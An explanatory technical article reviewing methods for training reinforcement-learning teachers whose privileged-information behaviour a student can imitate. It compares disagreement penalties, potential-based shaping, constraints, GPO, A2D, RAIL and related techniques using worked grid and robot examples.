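The reason depends on which values of λ Mammadov and colleagues tried. If any value was above 0.15, the tour was the teacher's best behaviour at that value, and training failed to reach it. We can infer the failure because a student that had learned the tour would have scored close to 1. It seems likely that they tried a value above 0.15, as Messikommer and colleagues had used weights as high as 1.9. If every value was below 0.15, the teacher was doing what its reward favoured. A designer would need to fix the training in the first case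 and the weight in the second, even though the student's score would look the same in both.

### Checks for a teacher that only appears imitable

The most useful check is to let the student act alone and measure its task return. Measuring how often it agrees with the teacher during the teacher's attempts can be misleading. In Corners, a student that guesses the first move and copies the other three matches the teacher on 81% of moves but reaches the target in only 25% of its own attempts.

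A second check is to freeze the finished teacher and use it to train a student from scratch on real rendered observations, without the proxy or the shared action decoder. The designer then trains another student in the same way from a teacher trained on the original reward. If the first student doesn't do better than the second, the penalty has not made the teacher's behaviour more useful to copy, however low the penalty has become. Neither Messikommer and colleagues nor Mammadov and colleagues report this test. It requires another set of images and another training run, so it makes more sense for a few finished teachers than for every value of λ.

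The new students should learn by DAgger as well as by behaviour cloning. Otherwise drift could make an imitable teacher look bad.

Plotting the penalty and the student's task return together throughout training also helps. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the training reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so a good result halfway through training doesn't guarantee a good final one. Similarly, *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that a language model learning from a teacher produced more and more repetitive output while its training loss fell overall. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) likewise proposes judging a teacher by how it changes the student, not by the reward it earns with its privileged information.

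If the penalty falls and the student's return does not rise, a few other measurements can narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering for a view bonus | Episode length and total view bonus | Both rise while fewer attempts reach the goal |
| Noisy actions | σ, and the difference in preferred actions before dividing by σ² | σ rises and the difference stays the same |
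| Errors in the proxy | Disagreement with the real student on newly rendered states | It is much higher than the proxy predicts |
| Early failure | How each attempt ends | More attempts end in cheap failures |
| One hidden choice | Disagreement at each step, and the student's success when acting alone | One large spike, then near-perfect agreement and a low success rate |

The new images for the proxy check should include rare states, because an average over ordinary attempts could hide a large error at a critical moment. For the noise check, the designer can also run the teacher without random variation. If the teacher's most likely actions still solve the task but a new student still can't copy them, the wider spread of actions has lowered the penalty without making the behaviour easier to imitate.

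## Can the reward be changed in a way that avoids both failures?

One well-known kind of added reward provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it can't make hovering or standing still optimal for the teacher. For the same reason, it can't make an optimal teacher easier to copy.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), its potential. On each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

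$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole attempt, the discounted total of these extras is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero where an attempt ends, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total added reward then depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies keep their order.

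In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a small version of the circling bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back earn a total of 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them. With potentials that rise by 3 per step forward, a step back also loses 3, so the two steps total −2, as they did originally.

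The same change would stop a drone from hovering to collect a view bonus. Let Φ be 0.05 when the camera points at the gate and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. The drone gains 0.0495 when it turns towards the gate, loses 0.0005 for each step it keeps looking, and loses 0.05 when it looks away or the flight ends. If it starts with the gate out of view, the discounted total is zero whether it hovers, faces the gate all the way or never looks, so the bonus no longer gives it a reason to hover or to look at the gate.

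In Corners, the straight walk beats the tour by 0.12, and no potential-based shaping changes that. If the student can't copy any of the best policies under the task reward, it can't copy any of the best ones under the shaped reward either. This kind of shaping can't even break a tie between two equally good grasps when only one leaves the drawer handle visible.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to be sure it won't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) goes beyond added terms and characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the set of best policies. None of them can remove an imitation gap of this kind, because the teacher's best policies stay the same and the student still can't imitate them.

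Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting from different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping might help where a disagreement penalty has already made an imitable behaviour the best one but training fails to find it. In Corners, for example, a potential that rose with each new corner visited might lead a penalised teacher to the tour. Combining shaping with a disagreement penalty in this way appears to be untested.

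Policy invariance doesn't guarantee good results, either. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) report that methods with policy invariance often did worse than training on the designer's extra reward.

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged is more useful when applied to the student's reward than to the teacher's, since the student's best policy is what the designer wants. Walsman and colleagues shape the student's reward in ELF Distillation. One student only imitates the teacher, and its estimated return from each observation becomes the potential used to shape the reward of a second student, which learns by reinforcement learning. According to Li and colleagues, the drawback is that the two students have to split the simulator time.

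### Penalty, cap or floor

A reward that makes the teacher imitable has to change which behaviour is best. Ideally, the new best behaviour would be the policy with the highest task return among those that use only the student's observations. In Corners, this is the tour.

A weighted penalty does this in principle. Suppose that the student can learn any policy its observations allow, and that training finds the best possible pair of teacher and student. The pair always has the option of both following the student's best policy, with no disagreement. Whatever pair training finds must do at least as well under the penalised reward, so its total disagreement $D$ satisfies

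$$D\;\le\;\frac{J^*_T-J^*_S}{\lambda}$$

where $J^*_T$ is the highest task return open to the teacher and $J^*_S$ the highest open to the student. In Corners the right-hand side is 0.12/λ. As λ grows, the disagreement has to vanish, and the teacher is left with the best of the imitable policies.

With a real student, though, a large λ can favour doing nothing, as the two-route example showed. A designer could avoid choosing λ by stating a limit instead:

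| Formulation | What training looks for | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | highest task return minus λ times disagreement | the weight λ |
| Cap | highest task return with disagreement below a limit | the largest acceptable disagreement |
| Floor | lowest disagreement while still doing the task | the lowest acceptable task performance |

*Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning in general, argues for constraints over fixed penalties. A penalty weight has no meaning on its own, and a poorly chosen one makes training solve the wrong problem. With a constraint, the designer specifies the desired outcome in its own units. For teachers, this argument favours the floor more than the cap, because a designer can say that a robot should open the drawer in 95% of attempts but would struggle to say whether a KL divergence of 0.1 is acceptable.

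Li and colleagues use a cap in their method, Guided Policy Optimization (GPO). Their teacher's reward contains only the task reward. The disagreement enters as a direct pull on the teacher's action probabilities, with a weight α that changes during training. For a target disagreement $d$ and a constant $k$ above 1, the rule is

$$\alpha\leftarrow k\alpha\ \text{ if } D>kd,\qquad \alpha\leftarrow \alpha/k\ \text{ if } D<d/k$$

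where $D$ is now the average disagreement per step. If the student falls behind, the pull gets stronger and holds the teacher back until the student catches up. A fixed λ can't make this adjustment. If $d$ is too small, though, α keeps growing and hinders the teacher's own learning.

GPO has no reward penalty to steer the teacher away from places where the student fails, and it may not need one. If the teacher's policy is kept close to that of a student that can't see lava, the teacher will sometimes step into the lava too, and the task reward will then encourage it to go around.

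An average over all steps can hide a large disagreement at one step. Picking one of four targets at the start of a 100-step attempt adds 1.39 to the total disagreement but only 0.014 to the average, so it would pass a cap of 0.02. Li and colleagues' second version, GPO-clip, checks individual actions instead. Once the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities for an action leaves a set range, GPO-clip stops pushing the teacher's probability further from the student's and pulls it back. At the first step in Corners, that ratio would be 4.

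GPO-clip generally did best in Li and colleagues' tests on simulated robots with noisy observations and on 15 memory tasks. The limit still needed tuning, because looser limits helped on easy memory tasks but hurt on hard ones. In the hard tasks, the student's memory couldn't hold what it needed, and the teacher moved permanently beyond what the student could imitate. On one of them, both versions of GPO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

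Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, trains one policy on a designer's extra reward $h$ alone and treats the task reward it earns as the minimum a second policy should earn. It trains the second policy on $(1+\alpha)r+h$, where $r$ is the task reward. The weight $\alpha$ rises while the second policy earns less task reward than the first, and falls once it earns more. With HEPO, even extra rewards written by non-experts led to expert-level task performance.

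With a disagreement penalty, this floor would be far too low, because a policy trained on the penalty alone could stand still and the teacher would only have to do as well as that policy. EIPO, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues describe, takes its floor from a policy trained on the task reward alone. That floor would be too high, because it would rule out the detour round the lava. The teacher's designer would have to choose a floor between these two.

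A floor on the average has a loophole of its own. In the two-route example with the less accurate student, a teacher could take the short route in three-quarters of its attempts and stand still in the rest. Its average return would be 6, the same as on the long route, with a disagreement of 2.76 instead of 3.20. If every attempt has to reach the goal, standing still is no longer allowed and the long route has the least disagreement. No penalty weight could produce that result. (With a student below about 90% accuracy, errors on the long route would outweigh the forks, and even this rule would pick the short one.)

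### Christiano's game

The idea of being as imitable as possible while always doing the task comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a blog post republished on the website Arbital. Christiano wanted to train AI systems by imitation even when they can't do everything a human can. The proposal is a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, a human, always performs the task. Within that rule, he tries to look like Arthur.
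- **Arthur**, an AI system, is told nothing about the task and tries to look like Hugh.
- **Eva**, another AI system, sees what both of them produce and guesses which is which.

Hugh corresponds to the teacher, Arthur to the student and Eva to the measure of disagreement. Only Hugh's rule connects the game to the task. Without it, Hugh and Arthur could both do nothing, and Eva couldn't tell them apart. The rule lets Eva identify Arthur when he fails at the task, as long as she can recognise failure.

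Christiano's post *Against mimicry* shows how a human's occasional failures can lead an imitator to fail every time. In its example, a human stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the human sometimes does. By many measures, the robot imitates the human best by knocking the pile over every time. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the human's is then ln 20, or about 3, whereas stacking slowly makes it infinite because the human never stacks slowly. In the game, Hugh would slow down and stack the blocks every time, so that the robot could copy a success.

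Christiano says that Arthur can learn whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move. More precisely, the intersection fails at a task if Eva can divide the ways of doing it into a "Hugh" group and an "Arthur" group such that neither player can learn to succeed by a method from the other's group.

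In Corners, the intersection includes the tour but not the straight walk. The game would also expose the hidden choice that SITT barely penalizes. Suppose that Hugh walks straight to the target and Arthur walks straight to a random corner. After seeing one attempt from each, Eva can identify Arthur if he misses the target and has to guess if he doesn't, so she is right 87.5% of the time. If both make the tour, she can only guess. SITT misses this because it measures disagreement only during the teacher's attempts.

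The proposal requires that Eva can tell success from failure and that the game reaches an equilibrium. Hugh must also understand Eva's judgments well enough to know what to change. For this, Christiano suggests detailed feedback, a transparent model or explanations from Eva. Experience with generative adversarial networks, the image-generation method that the game is based on, also suggested that Eva and Arthur need to be about equally capable.

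Another of Christiano's posts, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives an example of how Hugh might adjust. In a video game, Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur may then try to collect stars and score badly, although it could have matched Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh can fix this by finding out what Eva has learned, no longer collecting stars and letting Eva train again. Eva also has to train against all of Arthur's earlier strategies, because otherwise the two could cycle through the same strategies.

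A human who understands Eva's rule can plan such a change, but a robot's teacher that learns by trial and error may not find it. If the teacher in Corners tried the tour before the student had learned it, Eva would immediately recognise it as the teacher's. The game sets a better target than the penalty does, but the teacher faces the same obstacle in reaching it.

Some of Christiano's reasons for the proposal also don't carry over to robots. He valued that only Hugh optimises for consequences in the world, because this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely. But a teacher trained by reinforcement learning also optimises for consequences. For tasks beyond the intersection, Christiano relies on a further bootstrapping scheme, which he is less certain about.

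### The smallest change that works

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies how to change a reward as little as possible so that an agent adopts an acceptable policy. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state. Under the new reward, every deterministic policy within ε of the best must use only admissible actions in the states it visits. The designer also wants the agent to do well under the original reward.

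The margin matters because a teacher's training rarely finds the exact optimum. In Corners with λ at 0.1, the tour earns 0.84 and the straight walk earns 0.82 after the penalty, ignoring discounting. The tour is the best policy, but a teacher that learned the straight walk instead would lose only 0.02.

Finding the smallest change to the reward is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating it is hard, for approximation factors up to nearly the square root of the number of state–action pairs, which would be almost 20 for a grid with 100 states and four actions. Making the agent adopt one chosen policy is much easier. The hard part is finding which of the many admissible policies requires the smallest change.

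The problem is easy when actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can treat each state separately by raising the reward of the best admissible action and lowering any other reward that exceeds a threshold. For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the required change grows at least in proportion to the return lost by switching from the best policy to the best admissible one, so a tiny change can't be enough if imitable behaviour earns much less task reward than the best policy.

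They also built an algorithm that searches for small changes to the reward, and its results show that the smallest change isn't always the best for the task. In one small grid, the agent could reach either of two admissible goals, one worth 10 and the other worth 5. The algorithm steered it to the goal worth 5 because that required less change to the reward.

The hardness result is less discouraging for a robot's teacher, because a designer can make large changes to rewards in a simulator as easily as small ones. A designer who knew which actions to rule out could attach a huge penalty to each.

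The main difficulty is that the student's ability to imitate an action depends on what the teacher does in other states. For example, going left at a fork is imitable if the teacher also goes left at every fork that looks the same to the student. Banihashem and colleagues' main results, however, assume a fixed list of admissible actions for each state. They also consider only deterministic policies, but a student without memory may need to act at random.

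### Rewarding the teacher for the student's return

The most direct objective for the teacher is the task return of the student that copies it. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020) use this objective in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*. A perfect imitator averages the teacher's actions, so they adjust the teacher to maximise the return of that averaged policy. They prove that an exact version of their method reaches the best policy available to the student, if the networks can represent it. By contrast, they note that a student can disagree only slightly with its teacher and still have an arbitrarily low return.

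This objective rewards the teacher according to the student's return on the task, so neither failure benefits the teacher. If the teacher stands still, the student learns to do the same and gets no reward. A teacher that only looks easy to imitate gains nothing either, because the student's return doesn't improve. The teacher can exploit only flaws in the task reward itself or errors in estimating the student's return.

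The exact calculation is intractable because it requires collecting many situations that fit the same observations and working out how a change in the teacher would alter everything the student does later. The practical algorithm, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), approximates it. The student acts, and the teacher learns to favour actions that led to good results when the student chose the actions that followed. The student then imitates the updated teacher.

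Warrington and colleagues tested A2D on two small grids. In Frozen Lake, only the teacher can see the weak ice. In Tiger Door, the student can press a button that reveals the hazard. The reward is −2 for each action, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

| Task | Best return with full information | Student copying that teacher | Best return open to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
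| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

A2D reached the best return the student could achieve in both. It also worked in a driving simulator, where a child runs out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. A teacher that knows whether the child is there brakes only when necessary, so its student learns to drive too fast. A2D's student avoided the collisions, though it learned more slowly than one that copied a fixed teacher.

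This approach loses some of the efficiency that justifies using a privileged teacher. Warrington and colleagues often got the best results when the student chose every action from the start, which requires the student's observations at every step. For a robot with cameras, this means rendering every image. The approximation can also bias the teacher's updates, although they report that the bias is usually small. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that A2D needs a teacher it can modify and train from scratch, so it can't use an existing fixed one.

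Li and colleagues, whose method, GPO, competes with A2D, argue that A2D's teacher can still drift away from a student that fails to keep up. The basic form of GPO prevents this by resetting the teacher to the student's policy after every round. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the student then improves as if it were trained by reinforcement learning, even though it only imitates the teacher.

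Their two-door example, in which the left door gives twice the reward when correct, shows why. Suppose both policies start by choosing each door half the time. A small update might raise the teacher's probability of choosing left to 52% when left is correct, but lower it only to 49% when right is correct, because the reward is half as large. The student learns the average, 50.5%. The teacher restarts from there, and after many rounds the student always opens the left door. If the teacher finished training before the student imitated it, the teacher's actions would no longer reflect the difference in rewards.

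A designer could also train a new student after every update to the teacher and use the student's score as the teacher's reward. Some work on language models uses a version of this that needs less computation. SITT's drawer task has 1,500 training rounds, so the full version would require training 1,500 students.

If the student's return is the objective, a designer could drop the teacher and train the student directly. This worked easily for the two doors. But in Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, reinforcement learning from images had not found a good policy after 400,000 steps, while A2D had found the best policy in both.

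## What works without changing the teacher's reward?

A designer can also withhold the private information from the teacher. A teacher that doesn't know the target corner has to search for it, and the student can imitate that search.

### Limits set by hand

The most direct way is to limit in advance what the teacher may observe or do. Mammadov and colleagues cite one example, DiPCAN, a method for steering a robot through crowds, but describe it in two different ways. In May 2026 they wrote that it constrains the teacher's action space, the set of actions it can choose from. In November they wrote that it restricts the teacher's observations to facts the student is known to be able to recover.

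The November description is probably the right one. In *DiPCAN*, Monaci, Aractingi and Silander (2022) first trained a navigation policy on exact pedestrian positions from a simulator, then trained a second network to supply the same knowledge from the robot's narrow camera view. Their abstract describes different inputs for the two networks and mentions no limit on the robot's actions. Verdict's summary of a Naver patent application, which appears to cover the same method, mentions no such limit either. However, the abstract doesn't specify whether the teacher knew about every pedestrian or only those the camera could have seen, so it doesn't confirm that Monaci and colleagues restricted the observations.

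In some of the tasks that Mammadov and colleagues used to test RAIL, a designer could easily limit by hand what the teacher sees. In Corners, the designer would delete the four numbers that tell the teacher which corner is the target. In TunnelVision, the designer would hide the six cells that the student can't see. CollectHealth is harder because listing only the boxes now in view would hide too much. The student has its last five images and may remember a box that has just left the frame. In QuarterCheetah, the designer would have to work out which of 17 joint positions and velocities a student could recover from the right half of four images, which isn't obvious.

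If the limit is too loose, the teacher still relies on something the student can't see, but a limit that is too tight can stop the teacher from learning the task, even though its reward is unchanged. Suppose a designer hid all the obstacles in TunnelVision from the teacher. Each cell starts with a 50% chance of holding an obstacle, the layout changes every time, and a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the attempt. The teacher would have to guess a route. If its guesses reached the goal less than one time in ten, it would lose more than 0.8 on average. Turning on the spot for all 80 steps would lose only 0.8, so the teacher would do best by never setting out. A teacher with too large a disagreement penalty can end up doing the same.

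Limiting the agent's actions can also both help and hurt the student. In TunnelVision, the agent can step sideways without turning. If a designer forbade this, the agent could enter only the cell it faces, so the student would always see a cell before entering it. But a teacher that sees every neighbouring cell would never turn towards a blocked one, so it would never show the student how to turn again after finding the way blocked. If the designer forbade turning too, the agent could move only in a straight line and would never reach the goal in the opposite corner.

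### How RAIL learns what to hide

RAIL replaces the designer's judgement with a learned filter. It has one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's. Each turns an observation into an embedding, a list of 64 to 256 numbers. A single policy chooses actions from the teacher's embeddings during training and from the student's when it runs on the robot afterwards. There is no separate step in which the student learns to copy the teacher's actions.

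This works only if the two embeddings of the same situation are nearly identical. Each round of training begins with the teacher acting in the simulator, which records what the teacher and student would each observe at every step. The encoders then train on these pairs with three equally weighted losses, while the policy stays fixed.

The contrastive loss works like a matching test. The computer takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scores how well each teacher embedding $z^T_i$ picks out its own partner $z^S_i$ from all the student embeddings in the batch:

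$$-\log\frac{\exp(\kappa\,z^T_i\cdot z^S_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\kappa\,z^T_i\cdot z^S_j)}$$

All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The number κ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. The test also runs in the other direction, from student to teacher.

Corners shows why this loss removes private information. The agent always starts in the centre, so four teacher observations, one for each target, are paired with the same student observation and therefore the same student embedding. Encoding the target in the teacher's embedding wouldn't help match it to the student's, and would move the two further apart. The agent's position appears in both observations and does help with matching, so it stays in the embedding.

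The contrastive loss only requires each partner to be a better match than the alternatives. Suppose κ is at its starting value of 20, the batch size is 512, partners have a dot product of 0.9, and all other pairs are at right angles. The loss is then about 0.000008, which leaves almost nothing to reduce, but the partners are still 26 degrees apart, a difference large enough that a policy can react to it. The alignment loss therefore trains the encoders directly to bring partners together, regardless of the other embeddings.

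The stability loss protects the policy from changes in its input. When the encoders change, the policy may receive different numbers for a situation it has already mastered. RAIL saves a copy of the encoders before each round of encoder training. The stability loss then penalises changes that would make the policy's output differ from its output with the saved encoders.

After the encoders have learned, RAIL freezes them and trains the policy by PPO on the ordinary task reward, using the teacher's embeddings.

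### Why reward gradients must not reach the encoders

In most deep reinforcement learning, the reward trains every layer of the network, including those that process the observations. RAIL prevents the reward from training those observation layers. A gradient from the reward pushes a network to use any information that would earn more reward, and in Corners that includes the identity of the target corner.

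Mammadov and colleagues trained an end-to-end version, without the block. In Corners the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.28, about what it would get by guessing a corner. The student scored 0.18 in TunnelVision and 0.71 in CollectHealth. The three encoder losses were still in place, so they weren't strong enough to keep private information out when the reward encouraged letting it in. Even a small leak may be enough. Two embeddings with a dot product of 0.99 are nearly aligned but still 8 degrees apart, and a policy could learn to read the target from that difference.

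According to the summary of Naver's patent application, reinforcement learning trains the policy and the encoder of human positions together. If DiPCAN works the same way, only the hand-set choice of the encoder's inputs keeps private information out.

Blocking the gradient doesn't remove private information that the encoder passes on from the start. A new encoder has random weights, so it probably passes on the target corner along with everything else, and the policy could use it in the first few rounds. The stability loss would then favour keeping the resulting behaviour, while the other two losses pushed the encoder to remove the information that behaviour depends on.

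In Corners, the teacher's embedding did lose the information about the target corner. Mammadov and colleagues trained RAIL ten times, froze the encoders and trained small networks to predict the target corner from the teacher's embedding. They used only the first moment of each attempt, because the agent's later positions could reveal the target. The predictions were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Similar networks predicted the agent's coordinates perfectly.

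This test used only 100 attempts per trained model, so it could miss a faint trace of the target. RAIL's student never failed, which is better evidence that the teacher could not read the target. A teacher that could read it would walk straight to it, and a student using the same policy would then fail in most attempts. Mammadov and colleagues ran the prediction test only in Corners, so the small imitation gap is the only evidence for the other three tasks.

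### How well does it work?

| Task | RAIL teacher | RAIL student | Reinforcement learning on the student's observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | 2,628 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

No other teacher-based method in the comparison came close on all four tasks. SITT's best student success rate, for example, was 0.74. The May paper's results were the same for the two tasks it covered, with student scores of 1.00 in TunnelVision and 0.98 in CollectHealth.

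On QuarterCheetah, RAIL's teacher scored 2,628, well above the 2,187 of the unmodified teacher, which could use all the information. Hiding information from a teacher can't raise the best return it could reach, so the difference must come from how well each one trained. The unmodified teacher and the policy that learned directly from images both needed a reduced learning rate to stay stable, but RAIL is not listed as needing one. Part of RAIL's lead over direct reinforcement learning may therefore come from more stable training, which is useful to an engineer but provides little evidence about imitation.

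Mammadov and colleagues also removed RAIL's components one at a time. The table gives the student's score, with the teacher's in brackets.

| Version | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.99) | 2,510 (2,628) |
| No alignment loss | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.78 (0.92) | 2,477 (2,635) |
| No stability loss | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.53 (0.55) | 0.95 (0.97) | 2,343 (2,353) |
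| Reward gradients reach encoders | 0.28 (1.00) | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.93) | 1,899 (2,283) |
| No shared encoder layers | 0.89 (0.91) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.98 (0.98) | 1,690 (1,814) |

Without the alignment loss, the teacher mostly does well but the student does worse. Without the stability loss, the student stays close to the teacher, but both fail almost half the time in TunnelVision, with large differences between runs. So a method that leaves the reward unchanged can still break the teacher's task learning, in this case because the policy's input keeps changing.

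The last row is about the layers that the two encoders share in the November version. Without shared layers, that version scored 0.60 in TunnelVision, but the May version scored 1.00 with fully separate encoders. Some other setting must also matter, and neither paper identifies it.

RAIL has no counterpart to SITT's λ, and its three losses had equal weights throughout, but other settings varied between tasks. The number of encoder updates per round was 1 in Corners and 12 in CollectHealth, and the length of the embedding also varied. In Corners, the student's average success rate was about 0.9 with batches of 128 or 256 and 1.00 with batches of 512 or more. The other tasks were much less sensitive to batch size.

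The learned filter doesn't depend on the reward, so a designer can reuse it for a new task. Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders after one task and trained a new policy for another, using only the teacher's observations. In one test the agent first learned to collect medical kits and avoid rubber ducks, then had to do the reverse. The student scored 0.83 on the new task without training on any images from it, while RAIL trained on that task from scratch scored 0.84. Two similar tests in modified versions of Corners and TunnelVision gave perfect scores. If this holds on real robots, it would avoid most of the rendering for every task after the first.

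For the first task, though, RAIL needs pairs of observations from the same instant, which are easy to get in a simulator but may be hard to get elsewhere. As published, it renders the student's view of every state the teacher visits, while SITT's drawer experiment rendered images for only a small share of its robots. RAIL still took less time in QuarterCheetah than reinforcement learning from images, about four hours compared with seven. It might work with images for only a fraction of the states, but Mammadov and colleagues did not try this.

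RAIL's tests were all in simulation and did not include SITT's drone or drawer tasks. RAIL also offers no guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns. Under the theory cited for it in May, contrastive learning recovers exactly the shared information if the teacher's and student's private facts are independent once the shared facts are known. That theory does not cover a policy that is learning at the same time and changing which situations come up.

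### What the teacher gives up

A teacher without private information can still perform worse than one with it, and in some tasks it must. In Corners, even the best tour earns 0.84, compared with 0.96 for walking straight to the target. RAIL's success rate of 1.00 doesn't reflect this loss because it counts slow and fast successes equally. No method can avoid this part of the loss if the student must copy the teacher exactly, because the student doesn't know where the target is.

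RAIL's teacher may also have to explore more. Knowing the target makes it easier to find a good strategy, and RAIL removes that information. This did no harm in Corners and TunnelVision, because an agent with only the student's observations can learn both tasks. In a task where such an agent almost never succeeds, RAIL's teacher might also fail to learn. An ordinary teacher would at least learn the task, even if the student couldn't imitate it.

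RAIL could also remove information that a student could have remembered. Its encoders receive the current observation plus the previous action or a few recent images. If a robot reads a room number on a sign and needs it a minute later, the sign will no longer be in those images. The contrastive loss would then remove the number from the teacher's embedding as private information, although a student with a longer memory would know it. A designer could give the encoders a longer history, but the published tests don't include a task that needs one.

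### Holding the teacher back during training

A third option is to leave the teacher's information and reward unchanged but limit how far its policy moves beyond what the student can imitate. A2D trains the teacher in the situations that the student reaches, and GPO pulls the teacher's policy back towards the student's.

GPO never subtracts the disagreement between teacher and student from the reward, so the teacher gains nothing by crashing early or by standing still where agreement is easy. This prevents reward hacking that depends on the teacher choosing which states to visit.

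Li and colleagues compared these methods on simulated robots from the Brax collection. They hid all joint velocities from the student and added noise to its other observations, while the teacher received clean and complete data. GPO-penalty, the other full version of GPO, ranked behind GPO-clip, followed by PPO with a privileged critic, which has no teacher. The critic is a network that estimates future reward during training. The finished robot doesn't need the critic, so the critic can receive private information without creating anything for a student to copy.

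A basic version of GPO, in which the student learned only by imitation, came fourth, generally ahead of the remaining baselines, including A2D. It beat one of these baselines that trained a teacher and a student side by side but didn't pull the teacher back. The two methods differ mainly in the pull, so this is fairly direct evidence that the pull helps.

Methods that began with a fully trained privileged teacher did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. Li and colleagues didn't count the training that teacher needed, which was about as much as GPO needed from scratch.

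In the full versions of GPO, the student imitates the teacher and also learns from the task reward, using attempts in which the teacher chose the actions. When Li and colleagues removed the imitation, the student still did better on a simulated humanoid than PPO with a privileged critic. A teacher that visits useful places can therefore help a student that never copies its actions. In a memory task, however, a student that learned only by imitating GPO-clip's teacher did better than one that learned only from reward. Noise may favour learning from reward, and a task that depends on memory may favour imitation, but two examples are too few to be sure.

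### Repairing the student

Other methods leave the teacher unchanged and change how the student learns from it. Many combine imitation with the task reward. ADVISOR, by Weihs and colleagues, relies on the teacher where the student can imitate it and on the reward where it can't. In tests by Li and colleagues, ADVISOR did well on a four-legged robot when the student could observe everything. When the student couldn't, ADVISOR classified the teacher as impossible to imitate and did no better than plain PPO. The student can still learn from the reward in such cases, but it gains nothing from the teacher's training.

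COSIL, which keeps the student within a set distance of the teacher, failed less safely. Mammadov and colleagues found that its students succeeded in 28% of attempts in Corners and none in TunnelVision, collected 8% of the boxes in CollectHealth and scored −308 in QuarterCheetah. When the students had the missing information, they scored 100% on the first three tasks and 2,091 on the fourth, so the method itself was working.

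COSIL probably failed on these four tasks because staying close to the teacher is incompatible with doing the task. In TunnelVision, a student has to turn constantly to see where it is going, which the teacher has no reason to do. Mammadov and colleagues set COSIL's distance to 0.5 in every task, following Messikommer and colleagues, but tuned SITT's weight separately. COSIL might well have worked with a looser limit. Messikommer and colleagues used the same value on the drone and the drawer, where COSIL did far better than behaviour cloning, so its failure here doesn't mean it fails everywhere.

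Kim and colleagues keep imitation but change when the student queries the teacher. Their first method, CritiQ, starts with a cloned student and lets it act. A discriminator network learns to tell the student's attempts from the teacher's. The student then queries the teacher for the correct action only in states that the discriminator classifies as unlike any the teacher visited. DAgger, by comparison, queries the teacher in every state the student reaches.

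In the corridor from Weihs and colleagues, a cloned student with memory lacks only an example of what to do at an empty end. DAgger supplies that example, but it also adds conflicting labels for the middle of the corridor. If the discriminator worked perfectly, CritiQ would query the teacher only at the empty end and on the way back, where the teacher's answer is always the same. The student would walk to one end and turn round if the goal was missing. It would need 20 steps on average, the best possible for a student, without any change to the teacher.

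CritiQ can't teach an action that the teacher never takes, however well the student chooses its questions. In TunnelVision, the teacher would answer every question with a move, never with a turn to look around. In the two-door task with a listening option, it would never answer "listen". CritiQ therefore suits tasks where the student can build a search out of pieces of the teacher's behaviour, such as checking three boxes one after another. SITT or RAIL would be better where the student needs a kind of action that the teacher doesn't need.

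Kim and colleagues' second method, ReTRy, trains the student by reinforcement learning and uses the teacher only to choose where each attempt begins. The teacher takes over from states the student has reached and shows a way to recover, and later attempts start from states along these recoveries. The student therefore begins closer to success and has less to explore. It learns its actions from the reward instead of imitating the teacher, so conflicting labels don't arise. The method needs a simulator that can place the robot in any chosen state. Kim and colleagues report that both methods learned more efficiently and performed better than standard teacher–student training, in simulation and on real robots.

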